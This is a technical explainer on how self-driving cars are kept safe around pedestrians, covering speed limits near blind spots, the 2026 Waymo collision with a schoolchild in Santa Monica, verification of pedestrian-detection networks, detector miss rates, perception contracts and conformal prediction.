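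A slower car can more easily avoid a pedestrian who breaks traffic rules. Koschi and colleagues simulated a car at 13.8 m/s meeting a pedestrian who had walked onto a crossing against a red light. The car could avoid her only by swerving into the next lane, which might have been occupied. At 12.5 m/s, braking was enough. They also suggest that the car should not assume some people, such as a child playing beside the road, will obey the rules, even before they break one. That is the right default near children, and it slows the car only where children are present.

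### People the car cannot see

A detector cannot report a person behind a parked van, so the planner has to assume that someone may be there. Planners usually place a hypothetical pedestrian at the edge of each blind area and compute a reachable set for her. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends its predictions to hidden road users in this way. If nobody appears as the car approaches, its sensors cover more of the area behind the van, and the hypothetical pedestrian moves back with the edge of the blind area.

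The car must be slow enough to stop before the place where the imagined pedestrian might step out. If it brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, the stopping-distance formula gives a highest safe speed of about 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) when that place is 5 m ahead, and about 3.8 m/s (14 km/h) when it is 2 m ahead.

As the car draws level with the van, the clear road ahead of it falls to zero, so a car that used only this formula would stop beside every parked vehicle. The car can keep moving because the imagined person also needs time to cross the sideways gap between the van and the car's path. It is enough that the car can stop before she gets there. If the gap is 1.5 m and she runs at 3 m/s, she needs half a second. The car takes 0.2 + *v*/6 seconds to stop, so it may pass the van at 1.8 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Moving another metre away from the van would raise this to 3.8 m/s.

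### What caution costs in a crowd

The same rule applies to people in full view lining both sides of the road if the car does not assume they will stay there. The table gives the highest speed at which the car could stop before any of them reached its path.

| What the car allows people to do | People 2 m from its path | People 0.5 m from its path |
|---|---|---|
| Start from rest at 0.6 m/s², up to 2 m/s | 14.3 m/s | 6.5 m/s |
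| Start from rest at 2 m/s², up to 2 m/s | 7.8 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| Run at 3 m/s from the first moment | 2.8 m/s | The car cannot move |

At half a metre, a runner arrives before the brakes act. The table also shows that the permitted speed depends heavily on the assumed acceleration, which few passengers or pedestrians will ever hear about. Only that assumption changes between the first row and the second, and the permitted speed roughly halves.

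Pek and colleagues acknowledge that over long periods the sets can grow until they block the whole road. They therefore verify only a short stretch, long enough to reach a safe state, and let the planner use predictions of more likely movements beyond it. Many plans that look unsafe at first become acceptable once new measurements narrow the sets. This works well in ordinary traffic, but in a dense crowd the sets overlap the car's path even over the short stretch, and waiting does not help unless people move away.

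Probabilistic methods keep the car moving by accepting a small risk. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) let the designer choose a tolerance *ε*. The car must keep its minimum distance from every pedestrian, seen or unseen, over a coming period with probability at least 1 − *ε*. They explain that with zero tolerance, the car might be unable to move until it had seen the whole hidden area.

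To estimate this probability at a blind junction, Wang and colleagues simulate many approaches from the same position and speed. In each run the car drives normally until a pedestrian becomes visible and then brakes as hard as it can. The share of runs without a collision is the safety probability, *Ψ*. While driving, the car may choose only actions for which

expected rate of change of *Ψ* ≥ −*η*(*Ψ* − (1 − *ε*)),

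where *η* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *Ψ* is well above the required level, the car may let it fall. The closer it gets, the more slowly it may fall, and below that level it has to rise. Wang and colleagues prove that a car which starts at or above the required level and always obeys this condition stays there.

The proof assumes a model of how often people emerge and how they move. That model has to come from data, and it will differ between a school gate at 8:30 in the morning and the same street at midnight. Small risks also add up. If a car passes 20 blind spots an hour and accepts a risk of one in 10,000 at each, the guarantee permits a collision every 500 hours on average. A much lower rate requires a much smaller *ε*, and estimating the probability of such a rare event takes a very large number of simulated runs.

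In a crowded city, some use of probability seems unavoidable. The worst-case calculation is still useful there because it gives the speed at which the car could not hit any pedestrian who stays within the stated limits. A developer whose car drives faster can then be asked to justify the difference.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It draws on video from the car and a school camera.

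At about 8:30 in the morning, the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street. The weather was clear and the road dry. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, to the car's left. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). It braked but hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

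Waymo writes in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's filing with the regulator, lists a speed of 6 mph and places the car within its operational design domain. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed.

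Waymo also says that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this was difficult to verify because Waymo had released no video. Even if the figure is right, it compares only reactions after the girl appeared, in "this same situation". It does not show whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph beside a queue of cars outside a school.

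Waymo's figures suggest that the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph, the speed limit that applied 12 m earlier. This assumes that she appeared at the same distance ahead and that the car braked equally hard. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A car at 15 mph also travels less far before its brakes act.

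The methods in this section and the last would have allowed very different speeds. If a developer had applied the RSS exception for children behind parked vehicles to a queue, 17 mph would have been acceptable. A worst-case rule would have limited the car to 0.8 m/s along the whole queue, if the queue was a metre from the car's path and the hypothetical child ran at 3 m/s. Neither speed depends on the time of day or the school. A car that judged the risk from context, as Koopman and colleagues suggest, could have slowed down by a few miles an hour.

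NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 January with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. The agency described the SUV as double-parked, but NTSB later reported that it was in the queue at the stop sign. The difference affects what the car should have expected, since children often get out of cars waiting near a school. NHTSA also asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, and what it had changed in the system. NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its report on 3 March, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

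## Checking the neural network that detects pedestrians

The safety module described in the last section can plan around a pedestrian that the perception system reports, and around a blind area that might hide one. But if the detection network misses a pedestrian in full view, the module treats that part of the road as empty. Engineers can check the network by proving that small changes to an image do not change its output, and by counting the pedestrians it misses in images where people have already marked them.

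### Local robustness

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and the last produces scores, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian". Training sets the weights, often millions of them, so there is no written rule for recognising a pedestrian that an engineer could check.

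Local robustness means that the network gives the same answer for a given image and for every image close to it. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) writes this as

∀*x*′ ∈ P(*x*): *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*),

where *f* is the network, *x* is the original image and P(*x*) is the set of altered images. Usually P(*x*) contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than *ε*. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an *ε* of 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph. P(*x*) can also describe an image with a patch covered up.

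Testing cannot show that the network handles every small change to an image, because there are too many to try. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels contains 8,112 values. If each value can rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same, the number of possible images has 3,871 digits.

### Bound propagation with two neurons

Bound propagation covers all of these images at once by calculating a range for each neuron instead of a single value. The following network takes two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, as input and has two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂. It reports a pedestrian if its score is above zero.

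*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*score* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.3

For an image with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, the neurons output 0.8 and 0.2. The score is 0.3, so the network reports a pedestrian.

If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, then *x*₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and *x*₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. This puts *h*₁ between 0.65 and 0.95, and *h*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The score is at least 0.65 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.05, which proves that the network reports the pedestrian in every such image.

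With changes of up to 0.1, the same method fails. Now *h*₁ can be as low as 0.5 and *h*₂ as high as 0.4, so the lower bound on the score is −0.2. But no image produces both values, because *x*₁ would have to be dark for the first and bright for the second. Better tools keep the formulas for *h*₁ and *h*₂ as well as their ranges. Neither sum can be negative here, so the score simplifies to (2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.3 = *x*₁ − 0.3. This is at least 0.2, so the network is robust to these changes.

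With changes of up to 0.2, the sum inside *h*₂ can be positive or negative, so the tool treats the two cases separately. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the score is still *x*₁ − 0.3 and never falls below 0.1. If *x*₁ is smaller, *h*₂ is zero, and the tool finds that the image with *x*₁ = 0.4 and *x*₂ = 0.6 scores −0.1. This image is a counterexample because the network no longer detects the pedestrian in it.

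Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion cases. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar detectors, notes that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in practice calculate linear bounds on graphics processors and split cases only where necessary.

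### Bounding the box as well as the class

A detector proposes many boxes, each with four coordinates, scores for classes such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and usually an objectness score for how likely the box is to contain an object. The software then discards boxes with low scores. Because detectors tend to propose several boxes for the same person, non-maximum suppression also deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one.

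In *ROSAR*, a detector fails the robustness property if some altered image pushes the objectness below its threshold or changes the class. A detector can therefore satisfy the property even if the box moves off the pedestrian. To check the box's position, *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) bounds the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap.

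Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and bound propagation shows that each edge of the predicted box is within 4 pixels of the true edge. The shared area is then at least 32 × 92 = 2,944 pixels, and the predicted box is at most 48 × 108 = 5,184. Using both numbers in the IoU formula gives 2,944/(4,000 + 5,184 − 2,944), or 0.47. As in the two-neuron example, this calculation combines two extremes that cannot occur together, here the smallest shared area and the largest predicted box. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst box always has every edge at one end of its range, so a tool only has to compare those combinations. In this example, the worst box is 4 pixels too small on every side and has an IoU of 0.74. The exact calculation therefore proves that the predicted box meets their threshold of 0.5, which the simple calculation could not do.

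However, an IoU of 0.5 is a weak requirement for a self-driving car. A box with the right width but only half the right height meets it. Software that judged distance from a person's height in the image would then estimate that a pedestrian 22 m away was 44 m away.

### What tools could verify by 2026

The table gives the best tool's results on four of the competition's sets of problems, as Ladner and colleagues list them.

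| Network | Image | Permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified YOLOv2 object detector | 52 × 52 pixels | Every pixel, within a bound | 66 of 72 proved, no counterexamples |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million weights | 150,528 pixel values | From one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 proved |
| Classifiers of indoor objects, up to 7.4 million weights | 32 × 56 pixels | Camera moves of about 0.01 mm or turns of 0.00025° | 93 of 100 proved, 6 counterexamples |
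| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | Every pixel, by 1 to 15 levels | 0 of 45 proved, 36 counterexamples |

The VGG16 result shows that a large number of weights does not by itself prevent a proof. Difficulty also depends on how many neurons could switch on or off as the image changes within the allowed range, and few can if that range is small enough. The traffic-sign result is more worrying because two of those three networks classify more than 95% of German signs correctly. A network can therefore be accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail when pixels change by a few brightness levels.

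The YOLO result comes closest to verifying a pedestrian detector, but it is still far from covering one that a car would use. The main part of the original network was replaced with a much smaller one, and the property concerns the network's raw outputs, before non-maximum suppression. The input image is only 52 by 52 pixels, so a person who takes up a tenth of its height is about five pixels tall. A full-HD camera image has 767 times as many pixels. Mitra and colleagues judge that most realistic, state-of-the-art networks are too large to verify. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models.

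Probabilistic methods can check more of the detection process. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the range of a detector's outputs under random changes to the image, then formally verifies non-maximum suppression within that range. The guarantee limits how often these changes can make an object vanish, but does not rule it out. Another method, median smoothing, combines the detector's outputs on many noisy copies of an image. According to Lébé and colleagues, it needed 2,000 runs of the network for one detection. At ten images a second, a car would have to run its detector 20,000 times a second.

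Developers can also train networks to be more stable, though this usually makes them somewhat less accurate. One classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the tools could prove only 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of two brightness levels. Lébé and colleagues limit how far each layer of a detector can amplify a change. On KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car, a standard detector scored 78.7 out of 100 on clean images and 35.1 when an attacker chose the worst small change it could find. The modified detector scored 74.7 and 69.0. For a car, that gain in robustness is worth the lost accuracy, although tests against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger one.

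The verification tools need checking too. KeYmaera X checks every step of a proof, but most neural network verifiers require the user to trust a large program. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. On a set of small image networks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have been better there, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a false proof would have been hard to notice. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

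Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although real computers round. In detectors, rounding mainly matters when a score lies very close to its threshold, so *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, goes too far in calling conclusions that assume exact arithmetic "completely irrelevant". One of the competing tools, PyRAT, allows for rounding on ordinary processors.

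### A stable answer can be wrong

Faster tools would not solve the problem that nobody can write a formula that defines which images contain a pedestrian. Local robustness doesn't need such a formula, because it compares the network's output for one image with its output for similar images. If the network misses a man in a dark coat, a tool may still be able to prove it locally robust by showing that it misses him in every similar image too.

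If a proof starts from an image that a person has labelled, it shows that the network's answer is right for that image and its close neighbours. But the next image from the same street is rarely a close neighbour. When a woman in a black coat takes a step in front of a white wall, the pixels at the edge of her coat change from nearly white to nearly black, by perhaps 200 levels. A proof for changes of two levels doesn't cover the image after her step, or an image of her in a different coat. Proofs for 10,000 labelled images therefore cover only those images and their close neighbours, which leaves out almost everything a car will see.

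*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) proposes using a second network inside the specification. For example, the specification might require the driving network to stop whenever the second network recognises a stop sign. This makes the property precise enough to check, but the proof depends on how well the second network recognises stop signs. A similar property for pedestrians would hold even if both networks missed the same pedestrian.

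A third approach describes the scene instead of the pixels. In another of the competition's problem sets, one network generates a road image from five numbers: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. Verification tools check whether the estimate is right across a range of distances. The best tool proved 8 of 21 such properties and found counterexamples to 12. This check is much closer to what a self-driving car requires, but the proofs cover only road images that the first network can generate.

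The braking proofs depend on a perception contract, a stated relation between the pedestrian's true position and the car's estimate of it. Mitra and colleagues point out that network-verification tools cannot prove such a contract, because the true position is not one of the network's inputs. Engineers have to support the contract with measurements instead.

### How often detectors miss people

The miss rate is the share of labelled pedestrians in a set of images that the detector fails to report. It depends on the minimum score at which the software accepts a detection. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but makes the car brake for more shadows and posters, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate.

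An overall figure also doesn't show which misses are dangerous. A car that needs 17.6 m to stop can safely overlook a person briefly at 80 m, but not at 20 m. Developers should report misses separately by distance, darkness, rain and how much of the person is visible. Distance matters partly because a person twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. A child 1.2 m tall at 22 m looks as tall in the image as a 1.7 m adult at 31 m.

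*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compares eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of images. On average, the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. Average miss rates were similar for women and men, and for people with dark and light skin. These averages do not rule out a gap in poor light, so the study also examines brightness.

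An overall miss rate can hide a large difference between groups of pedestrians. If a detector misses 10% of adults and 30% of children, and one labelled pedestrian in 20 is a child, its overall miss rate is 11%. A safety argument based only on that figure would conceal how often the detector misses children, the group least able to look after itself.

The eight detectors are research networks that examine single camera images. A self-driving car sees the same child in many images, and often by lidar as well, so it should completely miss far fewer children. The improvement will be smaller if the images and lidar miss a child for the same reasons. For example, a child's small size could cause a miss in every image.

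### Braking for pedestrians at night

Track tests at night measure the whole system, from camera to brakes. The public results are for automatic emergency braking, which intervenes when a human driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, tested 23 cars, SUVs and small pickups in the dark with adult dummies that either crossed the road or walked along it. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half earned the lowest score or no credit. Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Evaluation* (2022) reports that only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both situations at every test speed.

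Real crashes fit this pattern. Autoblog (2022) reports an IIHS study in which emergency braking reduced collisions with pedestrians overall but made no difference at night, when about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths occur. An average over day and night would have made these systems look useful at night too.

The 2022 ratings are too old to describe new cars. IIHS requires better prevention of pedestrian crashes for its highest 2026 award, and 45 vehicles had already qualified when it announced the results. The ratings also do not apply directly to robotaxis with lidar, because lidar supplies its own light. A developer of any car can still copy the test, but should add child dummies at night. IIHS uses them only by day because child pedestrian cases are rare after dark, but a robotaxi that works through winter evenings will still encounter children.

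## Including detection errors in a guarantee about the whole car

Engineers cannot put the real perception system into a braking proof, because detection networks are too large and nobody has an exact model of how a camera turns a street scene into pixels. Researchers instead verify the whole car using a simpler description of the errors that the camera and network make. This description may be a firm limit on the errors, a table of how often each error occurs, or a limit calculated from a sample of recorded errors.

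### Perception contracts

A perception contract lists, for each true situation, the estimates that the perception system may produce. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with an imprecise speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit.

Mitra and colleagues write the contract as a relation *M* between the true state *s* and the estimate *s*-est. In the conformance step, engineers fit *M* to recorded pairs of true and estimated states, so that it covers the errors perception makes where the car will drive. In the correctness step, they prove that the car is safe as long as every estimate satisfies *M*. This proof can use the same methods as the earlier braking proofs, because the model no longer includes the network.

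Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define both steps using a set *R* of safe states that the car should never leave. For a car approaching a pedestrian, *R* could contain every state from which it can still stop in time. If *h*(*s*, *e*) is the estimate that perception produces for state *s* in conditions *e*, such as fog, then conformance means

*h*(*s*, *e*) ∈ *M*(*s*)

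for every state in *R* and all the conditions covered. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to". If *g* is the controller and *f* gives the car's next state, correctness means

*f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) ∈ *R* for every estimate *y* in *M*(*s*).

A car that starts in *R* then stays there, for the same reason that a loop invariant lasts for a whole drive.

Suppose the contract requires the estimated distance to a person standing in the road to be within 10% of the true distance. A car at 11 m/s needs 17.6 m to stop, with the brakes and delay of the first example. If the estimate is 19.4 m, the true distance is at least 19.4/1.1, which is just over 17.6 m. The car can therefore hold its speed until the estimate falls to 19.4 m, and must then brake.

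A single error limit in metres would make the car more cautious. If perception has to handle people up to 80 m away, a 10% error can reach 8 m, and a car that always allowed for 8 m would have to brake when it estimated that a person was 25.6 m away. Mitra and colleagues note that uniform limits like this work in fairly stable surroundings but become too restrictive as conditions vary. A contract can instead allow different errors at different distances.

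The contract also has to cover cases where perception misses a pedestrian entirely. It can permit a miss at 60 m, because the car will have time to look again, but not at 20 m. If the network misses 5% of pedestrians at 20 m, it breaks the contract and the proof no longer applies. Contracts therefore suit errors in measured distance much better than missed detections.

### Why the network alone cannot satisfy a contract

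Network-verification tools cannot prove conformance because the true distance is not an input to the network. For example, a network that estimated distance from a pedestrian's height in the image would give the same estimate for a child at 22 m and an adult at 31 m, and analyzing its weights could not show which of them was in front of the camera.

When a developer describes a car as "proved safe under a perception contract", the proof shows only that the car is safe if its perception estimates stay within the contract. The evidence that they do comes from measurements, and its strength depends on what share of the recorded estimates fell outside the contract and where the recordings came from.

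Engineers often work on both steps together. Mitra and colleagues describe methods for selecting, from the contracts under which the car is provably safe, the one that best fits the recorded data. Another method starts with the safety property and derives the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that would still guarantee it. This gives the team a target before they build the network.

Contracts can also help set the operational design domain. Engineers start with a wide range of conditions and fit a contract to the errors found in them. If the car is not provably safe under that contract, they remove some conditions and try again. Researchers used this procedure to find the light levels and sun angles at which an aircraft could land safely by camera. A robotaxi developer might use it to discover that the car should not drive towards a low sun.

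### Using a contract while driving

A moving car has only estimates of the true state, so it cannot check whether the latest one satisfies the contract. Miao and colleagues instead work backwards from each estimate to find every true state that could have produced it, a set they call the preimage. In the example above, an estimate of 22 m could come from any true distance between 20 m and 24.4 m. The car then acts on the most dangerous of these distances, 20 m.

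Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars that followed another vehicle in various weather and road conditions. One network estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, and another estimated the car's position in its lane. They trained a further network to predict the preimages from data, because calculating them was too complex. In 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe, the car with the correction stayed safe in 33 (73%) and took on average 2.8% longer to finish.

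Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to preimages that did not fully conform to the real errors. If the true state lies outside the set, acting on the worst state in the set may not be cautious enough. The researchers chose scenarios where the car had already failed, so the 12 failures do not mean that it fails in 27% of drives. The failures show that conformance was the weak point, so Miao and colleagues call their guarantees "semi-formal".

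### From miss rates to the chance of stopping

A probabilistic model allows for the detector sometimes missing a pedestrian, and calculates how often a miss prevents the car from stopping. The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many times the detector assigned each label to each kind of object.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, made a separate matrix for each 10 m band of distance from the car. They ran YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on front-camera images of 85 street scenes from the public nuScenes dataset. These are their counts for objects within 10 m of the car.

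| Detector's answer | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Other object | 0 | 165 | 0 |
| Nothing | 121 | 665 | 2,722 |

The detector found 31 of the 152 pedestrians, or about 20%. Badithela and colleagues left out detections that matched no labelled object, so the zeros in the last column do not rule out false alarms.

Dividing each count by its column total gives a probability. When a pedestrian is within 10 m, the detector outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.20 and "nothing" with probability 0.80. These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In this study, a state is the car's position and speed on a road divided into cells. At each step, the controller adjusts the speed as if the detector's output were correct.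 The probability of moving to a given state is the total probability of the outputs that lead to it.

A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the car is to satisfy a temporal logic formula. This formula requires the car to stop in the last cell before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting there, and not to stop in any earlier cell.

### Three looks at one pedestrian

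In a smaller example of such a calculation, a car travelling at 11 m/s approaches a woman standing in the road, and its detector checks for her at 50, 35 and 20 m. A single detection makes the car brake and keep braking. The car needs 17.6 m to stop, so a detection at any of the three checks would prevent a collision. The miss rates are invented and fall as she fills more of the image.

| Distance | Miss rate for this look | Chance that the car has still not seen her |
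|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 35 m | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| 20 m | 0.05 | 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 |

The car fails to detect the pedestrian in time on one approach in 500. Multiplying the error rates for individual images assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful if she wears the same dark coat in every image.

At 15 m/s, the car would need 30 m to stop, so the look at 20 m would come too late. The chance of missing her would be 20 times as high, at 0.04, even with the same detector. Using a single miss rate for all distances would give the wrong answer. The three rates average 0.183, and three looks at that rate would all miss her with probability 0.006, three times the correct figure of 0.002.

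The result also depends on whether the software remembers what it has seen. If the car had to detect her on all three looks to stop, it would succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 51%, instead of 99.8%. An earlier paper, *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021), includes an extreme case in which a fast car has to slow down at every step to stop in time. With a made-up confusion matrix, each of the first nine looks makes the car slow down with probability 12/15, and the last look is right with probability 10/15. The car therefore stops correctly with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

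The 2023 study has the same weakness, since its car reacts to each detector output without considering earlier ones. With the YOLOv3 counts, the slowest car met the requirement only about 20% of the time, and faster cars did worse. Using a separate matrix for each distance roughly doubled the probability of meeting it at low speeds. Badithela and colleagues also generated random matrices to represent better detectors, and the probability came close to 1 only when the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians.

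The 20% figure is not an estimate of how often a real car would stop, because the detector was trained on a different set of images, it used a single camera, and the software did not track objects from one image to the next. The formula also counts stopping too early as a failure. The study's method is more useful than its figure, because a developer can put the counts for a better perception system into the same calculation.

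The calculation also works in reverse. If the car is allowed to miss the woman on at most one approach in 10,000, and the miss rates of the first two looks stay the same, the third look must miss her no more than 0.25% of the time. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool called Pacti that derives perception requirements this way for larger systems.

Miss rates measured on a small sample add further uncertainty. Suppose the rates in the example came from 100 test images at each distance, with 40, 10 and 5 misses. The upper limits of the usual 95% confidence intervals are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.11, so the chance of missing her could be about 0.01, five times the original estimate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) includes this uncertainty in the model by giving each transition a range of probabilities. The model checker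 calculates the worst result that the ranges allow, and a further step estimates how likely the ranges are to fit a new environment. This worst result is much better evidence for a safety argument than a single figure such as 0.002.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates a limit on the next error from a sample of past errors, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve or any other known pattern. Engineers record *N* calibration examples in which they know both the true distance and the estimate. They sort the errors by size and choose an acceptable failure probability *α*. The limit *q* is the error at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*) in the sorted list, rounded up to a whole number. As Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, set out, the guarantee is

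P(next error ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − *α*.

With 99 examples and a failure probability of 5%, *q* is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 m, the next error will be at most 1.2 m with probability at least 95%.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest of the 100. Cases drawn independently from the same streets and weather are exchangeable. A hundred successive images of one man are not exchangeable with an image of a different man tomorrow, nor are sunny recordings with a rainy drive.

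The guarantee is also an average over everyone the car meets, so it can hide a higher failure rate for children, just as an overall miss rate can. A developer can avoid this by calibrating separately on children, but then needs enough examples of children alone.

Missed detections are also hard to include, because a missed person has no estimated distance. Engineers could count each miss as an infinite error. But if 5% of the calibration examples were misses, conformal prediction would give an infinite 99% limit, and the car could never safely move.

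### The cost of 50 decisions

A car that makes ten decisions a second for five seconds relies on 50 estimates. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. If each estimate has a 1% chance of exceeding its error limit, the chance that at least one does so during the five seconds is at most 50 × 1% = 50%. The rule holds however the errors depend on one another, which makes it safer than multiplying miss rates but also much more pessimistic.

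To keep the total at 1%, each decision can have a failure probability of only 0.02%. The required position in the sorted list must not be greater than *N*, so

*N* ≥ 1/*α* − 1.

For *α* = 0.0002, this gives at least 4,999 calibration examples. Each must come from a separate approach, which supplies one error for each of the 50 decisions. With exactly 4,999 examples, the limit for each decision is the largest error recorded for it, so a single labelling mistake could make the limit too large to be useful.

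Engineers can collect less data if they record only the largest error in each approach. They then need one limit for the whole approach instead of 50, and 99 approaches are enough for a total failure probability of 1%. But that one limit has to cover every moment, so if errors reach 6 m when a pedestrian is 60 m away, the car would also have to allow for 6 m when she is 10 m away.

As a compromise, Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions, find the largest error within each region on every run, and calculate a separate limit for each region. The union bound then adds the failure probabilities for a few regions instead of many moments. With five distance ranges sharing the 1% equally, a developer would need 499 approaches through every range. An optimisation program chooses the region boundaries and can allow more failures where errors are large, which keeps the limits there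 from becoming too wide.

Geng and colleagues then compute the vehicle's reachable set, assuming that all errors stay within the limits. The probability that the vehicle stays inside this set for the whole run is at least the probability that the limits hold. For a street, engineers would check whether this set overlaps the places where pedestrians could be.

They tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions and a 95% target, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than those from the best earlier method that set its error limits by time. The error limits held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs. The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method.

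The second test used a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The method guaranteed about 21 cm of clearance from the wall, only slightly more than the 20 cm guaranteed by the earlier method. A 95% target would be far too low around pedestrians, since it allows the guarantee to fail in one run out of 20. Reducing this to one in 10,000, with the allowed failure rate divided equally among seven regions, would take at least 69,999 calibration runs through each region.

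### Acting on a set of possibilities

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible answers instead of a limit on distance. For a street, the set might contain "nobody", "pedestrian" or both. The car could then keep its speed only when the set contained "nobody" alone.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway, using a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The network chooses among 15 combinations of position and heading. The "shield" is a filter that permits an action only if it is safe for every combination in the predicted set.

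Scarbro and colleagues calibrated the sets to contain the true state with probability 95%, 99% or 99.5%. Higher settings made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but produced larger sets, for which the shield often permitted no action. At 95% the robot seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with a shield that assumed perfect perception, but at the higher settings it completed fewer. A car can usually brake when its perception is uncertain, but larger sets would make it brake for more false alarms.

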